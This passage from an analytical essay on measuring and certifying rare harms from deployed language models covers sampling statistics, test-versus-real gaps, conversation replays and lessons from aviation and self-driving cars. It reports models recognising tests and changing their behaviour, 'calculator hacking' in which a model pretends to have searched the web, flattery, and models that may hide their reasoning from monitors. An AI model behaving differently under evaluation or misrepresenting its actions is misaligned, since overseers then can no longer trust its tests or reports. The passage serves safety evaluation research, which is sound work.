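Published results often leave out what readers need for this correction. In the Claude 2 example, Kaur calculates a 95% range of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that led to a bad response. But the four prompts that did so could have produced anywhere from 4 to 20 bad responses out of 1,640. Anthropic mentioned that about half of the model's responses to one of the four prompts were bad, which suggests a strong correlation. Kaur reviewed nine such documents from leading developers and found only one result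 with exact counts of both harmful outputs and trials. None of the documents reported how strongly the outputs were correlated.

Random sampling from live traffic solves this problem for the period it covers, but that period may not be typical. Outputs from the same week share the same news, users and software updates. Suppose setting B's harm rate averages 1 in 2,000 over a year, and the weekly rate has a standard deviation of half that rate. A sample from a single week then can't estimate the yearly rate more precisely than 8,000 outputs spread over the year would, even if reviewers read a million outputs from that week. This matters less when comparing A and B if the developer samples both in the same weeks, because a bad week usually affects both.

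Such variation is common. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) tracked misbehaviour in ChatGPT across several releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series. Rates often varied more while one model was in use than they changed when the next model replaced it, though OpenAI also adjusted the models' instructions during that time.

### Test requests and real ones

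Before a new setting goes into use, there is no live traffic to sample, so developers rely on test requests. Finding no harmful answers in a sample of these tests doesn't limit how high the harm rate could be in real use. The system might cause harm only on a kind of request that the test almost never includes, and most real requests might be of that kind. To learn anything about real use from the test, developers need an assumption about how test requests relate to real ones.

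One such assumption is that no kind of request is more than w times as common in real use as in the test, apart from a share u of real requests that the test does not cover at all. Then

harm rate in use ≤ w × harm rate in the test + u

If w is 10 and u is zero, certifying a limit of 1 in 1,000 takes about 30,000 clean reviews instead of 3,000. If 1% of real requests are of a kind missing from the test, no number of reviews can bring the limit below 1 in 100.

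Kaur compared prompts from two public test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries that people had sent to chatbots, both by wording and by meaning, as represented by a language model. The test prompts' average similarity to each other was 0.18 by wording and 0.19 by meaning, but their similarity to the real queries was only 0.057 and 0.055. This gap may not be a fault, because the tests imitate attacks and most users are not attackers. Whether the tests resemble real attacks is unknown. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic, and thinks that building one matters more than enlarging the existing tests. The statistical method that Jones and colleagues use to forecast rare failures cannot settle whether the tests match real use, because it assumes that test requests and real ones come from the same distribution.

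Williams and colleagues narrow the gap by replaying real conversations. They cut off a user's conversation with an earlier model after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. An automated judge then labels the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The resulting forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates the same judge found after release. In 13 comparable cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replays predicted the direction correctly 12 times, while a test made of requests that had caused trouble before did so seven times. But many rates barely changed between models, and overall the forecasts were no better than assuming each rate would stay the same.

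The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had searched for something. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the real product, which engineers can fix. They also excluded business customers and conversations with attached files, so u includes any harm in those conversations.

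With errors this large, replays can't certify a setting only slightly below its limit. They are more promising for comparing A with B, because the developer can run the same conversations under both settings, and errors that affect both equally cancel out. Outsiders can do this less accurately with public conversations. Williams and colleagues' estimates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average when they used WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, and by a factor of 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent data.

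### When the system suspects a test

Current models often notice that they are in a test. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

A model that considers this possibility may still behave as usual. Evidence on whether it does is mixed, and any change in behaviour can be in either direction. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a test in which models could cheat on a task. After the author added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

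Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite pattern at OpenAI, where all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. The tests made the models look more dangerous than they were. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured changed its performance substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. A developer therefore cannot correct for a system's suspicion that it is being tested by assuming that tests always make it look safer than it is.

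Developers publish little about how much evaluation awareness changes a model's behaviour. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to check transcripts from its audits of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, awareness of a test appeared to have influenced a decision the model made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company barely estimated how this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. AISI also tested two earlier models, Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. Neither spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but AISI acknowledges that it could not rule out that awareness of the test changed their behaviour.

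If an unsafe system can recognise a test, clean outputs provide only limited evidence of safety, however many are checked. Suppose the system has a 50% chance of recognising the test and then behaves safely throughout. It would produce a clean sample at least half the time, whatever the sample size, so the likelihood ratio can never fall below 0.5. A developer who initially thought there was a 20% chance that the system was unsafe could never lower that estimate below 11%. Kaur makes the general point that if a system settles on one way of behaving once it suspects a test, all the evidence depends on that single choice.

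The developer therefore needs checks that the system cannot distinguish from real use. Replayed conversations come close to this. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell tests from real use, it classified at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.1% of replays and 5.4% of real conversations. Reviewing a random sample of live outputs is better still, because users sent the requests for their own reasons and the developer can choose the sample afterwards.

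### Harm that no reviewer sees

If reviewers catch only 1% of harmful outputs, it takes about 300,000 reviews with no harm found to certify that at most 1 in 1,000 outputs is harmful. No sample is large enough if reviewers catch none of them.

Some harm appears only after the review, so spot checks can't detect it. A reviewer can check whether investment advice sounds reasonable, but not whether the user will have lost their savings five years later. To measure such harm, the developer has to follow the people who received the advice. If the harm takes a year to appear, certifying a limit of 1 in 1,000 requires tracing about 3,000 people after that year, and by then the developer will probably have replaced the setting.

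Other harm is spread over many outputs, none of which is harmful alone. Suppose two lenders offer equally good loans. Setting B recommends each of them half the time, while setting A recommends the first 52% of the time. Reviewers would rightly pass every recommendation, but at a million outputs a day the tilt could move a lot of business. A program that counted the recommendations could detect the difference with about 9,800 outputs per setting, but only if someone thought to count them. Flattery can work the same way, since months of individually harmless flattering replies may leave a user badly overconfident.

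Reviewers may also miss a harm because they lack the knowledge to recognise it, or because the system has learned to make harmful output convincing. Planting known harms cannot measure how often this happens, because a developer can plant only what somebody has already recognised. Giving reviewers more information sometimes helps. A person who read only the final answer might see nothing wrong in a case of calculator hacking, but the automated judges could also read the model's reasoning. Williams and colleagues warn that reading the reasoning will stop working if future models reason less openly or learn to hide their intentions.

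Evidence of these harms has to come from outside the review. Complaints, court cases, medical records and user surveys can reveal harm from responses that looked harmless when reviewed. This evidence arrives late, and it rarely shows which setting was responsible unless the developer assigned users to settings at random and recorded the assignments.

### When one event outweighs the rest

A harm rate gives equal weight to a crude insult and a fatal overdose, unless the developer's definition excludes one of them. Weighting harms by severity improves the measure, but it makes sampling much less reliable if the worst harms are also the rarest.

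Suppose setting A causes 1,000 ordinary harms per million outputs, each a loss of 1 unit, and one catastrophe per million outputs, a loss of 10,000 units. The catastrophe makes up 91% of the expected loss, but a sample of 47,000 outputs has only about a 5% chance of containing one. In the other 95% of reviews, the developer would estimate the loss at about 1,000 units per million outputs, when it is 11,000.

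Spot checks can also rank two settings in the wrong order. If catastrophic answers tend to score just below the top of the proxy reward, setting B could cause two catastrophes per million outputs while halving the ordinary harms. Its expected loss would be 20,500 units, nearly twice A's, but an ordinary review would find B safer. If B instead halved the rate of catastrophes, showing this directly would take 47 million judgments per setting, which would cost about $294 million at the prices assumed earlier.

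Kaur identifies a harm rate below which larger tests are pointless. Suppose people can review at most 100,000 outputs and find no harmful ones. If the true harm rate is either some rate below about 1 in 72,000 or half that rate, this result cannot even halve the odds of the higher one. Kaur does not claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is this rare, because nobody has reliable rates. But for harms that might be, Kaur argues that developers should stop asking for bigger tests and rely on other kinds of evidence.

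The control itself can supply some of that evidence. If the base policy causes a catastrophe at most once in a trillion outputs, an exact quantilizer with q = 0.05 does so at most once in 50 billion, or once in about 137 years at a million outputs a day. No review of the quantilizer's outputs could establish this. The weak point is the base policy's rate. Certifying it by sampling would take three trillion clean outputs, so it has to come from an argument about why the base policy would not cause a catastrophe.

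A KL limit gives almost no such protection. If the base policy causes a harm once in a billion outputs, a limit of 0.1 nats still permits a rate of about 0.7%. The same limit permits about 2% for the harm in the earlier example, which has a base rate of 1 in 20,000. Making the harm 50,000 times rarer in the base policy therefore reduces the permitted rate only to about a third.

### Software too reliable to test

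Aviation engineers ran into this problem decades ago. A common target for software that could bring down an airliner is at most one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Showing this with 95% confidence takes three billion hours without a failure, by the rule of three, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no statistical method could avoid this problem. They considered models that extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, and found that these also need far too much testing. They also rejected the shortcut of having separate teams write several versions of the same program. If three versions each failed independently once in 1,000 hours, all three would fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. But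 engineers cannot confirm by testing that the versions fail independently, because joint failures are too rare to observe. A developer who stacks several AI judges faces the same difficulty, and judges do tend to miss the same errors.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion that year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that someone who starts with no strong beliefs and sees a system run for some time without failing should give it only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. After 3,000 clean outputs from setting B, the chance that the next 3,000 are clean is about 50%, and the chance for the next million is about 0.3%. To have 95% confidence in a clean day of a million outputs without relying on anything beyond the test, the developer would need to have seen about 19 million clean outputs.

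The usual reply is that engineers can add a safeguard simple enough to verify. Suppose a medical assistant recommends an overdose in 1 answer in 1,000, and a separate short program blocks any dose above a fixed maximum. The assistant is too complex to verify, but engineers can check every line of the program. If they are 99.9% sure that the program has no fault, and any fault in it would be unrelated to the assistant's mistakes, the probability that a given answer delivers an overdose is at most 1 in a million. This works for harms that someone can write down as a rule, such as exceeding a maximum dose, but nobody has such a rule for flattery.

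Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, also defends measurement where it is possible. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore shows that engineers can quantify software's reliability in at least one meaningful case, but doubts that this is practical in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require it, so a developer who only follows a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. AI developers could miss a similar chance if they decided not to measure common harms because catastrophic ones are impossible to certify.

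### What self-driving cars add

Kalra and Paddock also converted their mileages for self-driving cars into driving time. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years without a death to show that it matched the human record, and about 500 years to prove a 20% improvement.

Developers partly avoided this problem by putting cars into service and counting more common events. By January 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis had covered 56.7 million miles. Waymo's researchers reported about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on comparable roads. At the national rate, human drivers would have been involved in only about 0.6 deaths over that distance, so the data could show a large improvement in injuries long before they could show anything about deaths.

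Fewer injuries mean fewer deaths only if the two have the same causes. Kaur takes this rule from medicine, where a drug that lowers blood pressure counts as preventing strokes only if lower blood pressure predicts fewer strokes in the patients concerned. Serious injuries and deaths on the road have much in common, but a wrong dose and an answer that helps someone build a weapon have very little, so we learn almost nothing about weapon-building answers by counting wrong doses.

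The other lesson from cars is to collect evidence during use, starting small. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests, monitoring in training and use, and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Monitoring can cover far more outputs than reviewers can, but monitors, like reviewers, have to recognise the harm. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch AI agents' misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

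Starting with a small share of users can also miss a harm that is rare enough. If a developer gives setting A to 1% of users, producing 10,000 outputs a day, a catastrophe that happens once in a million outputs would take 100 days on average to appear. Even with perfect monitoring, a two-week trial would have about an 87% chance of ending without one.
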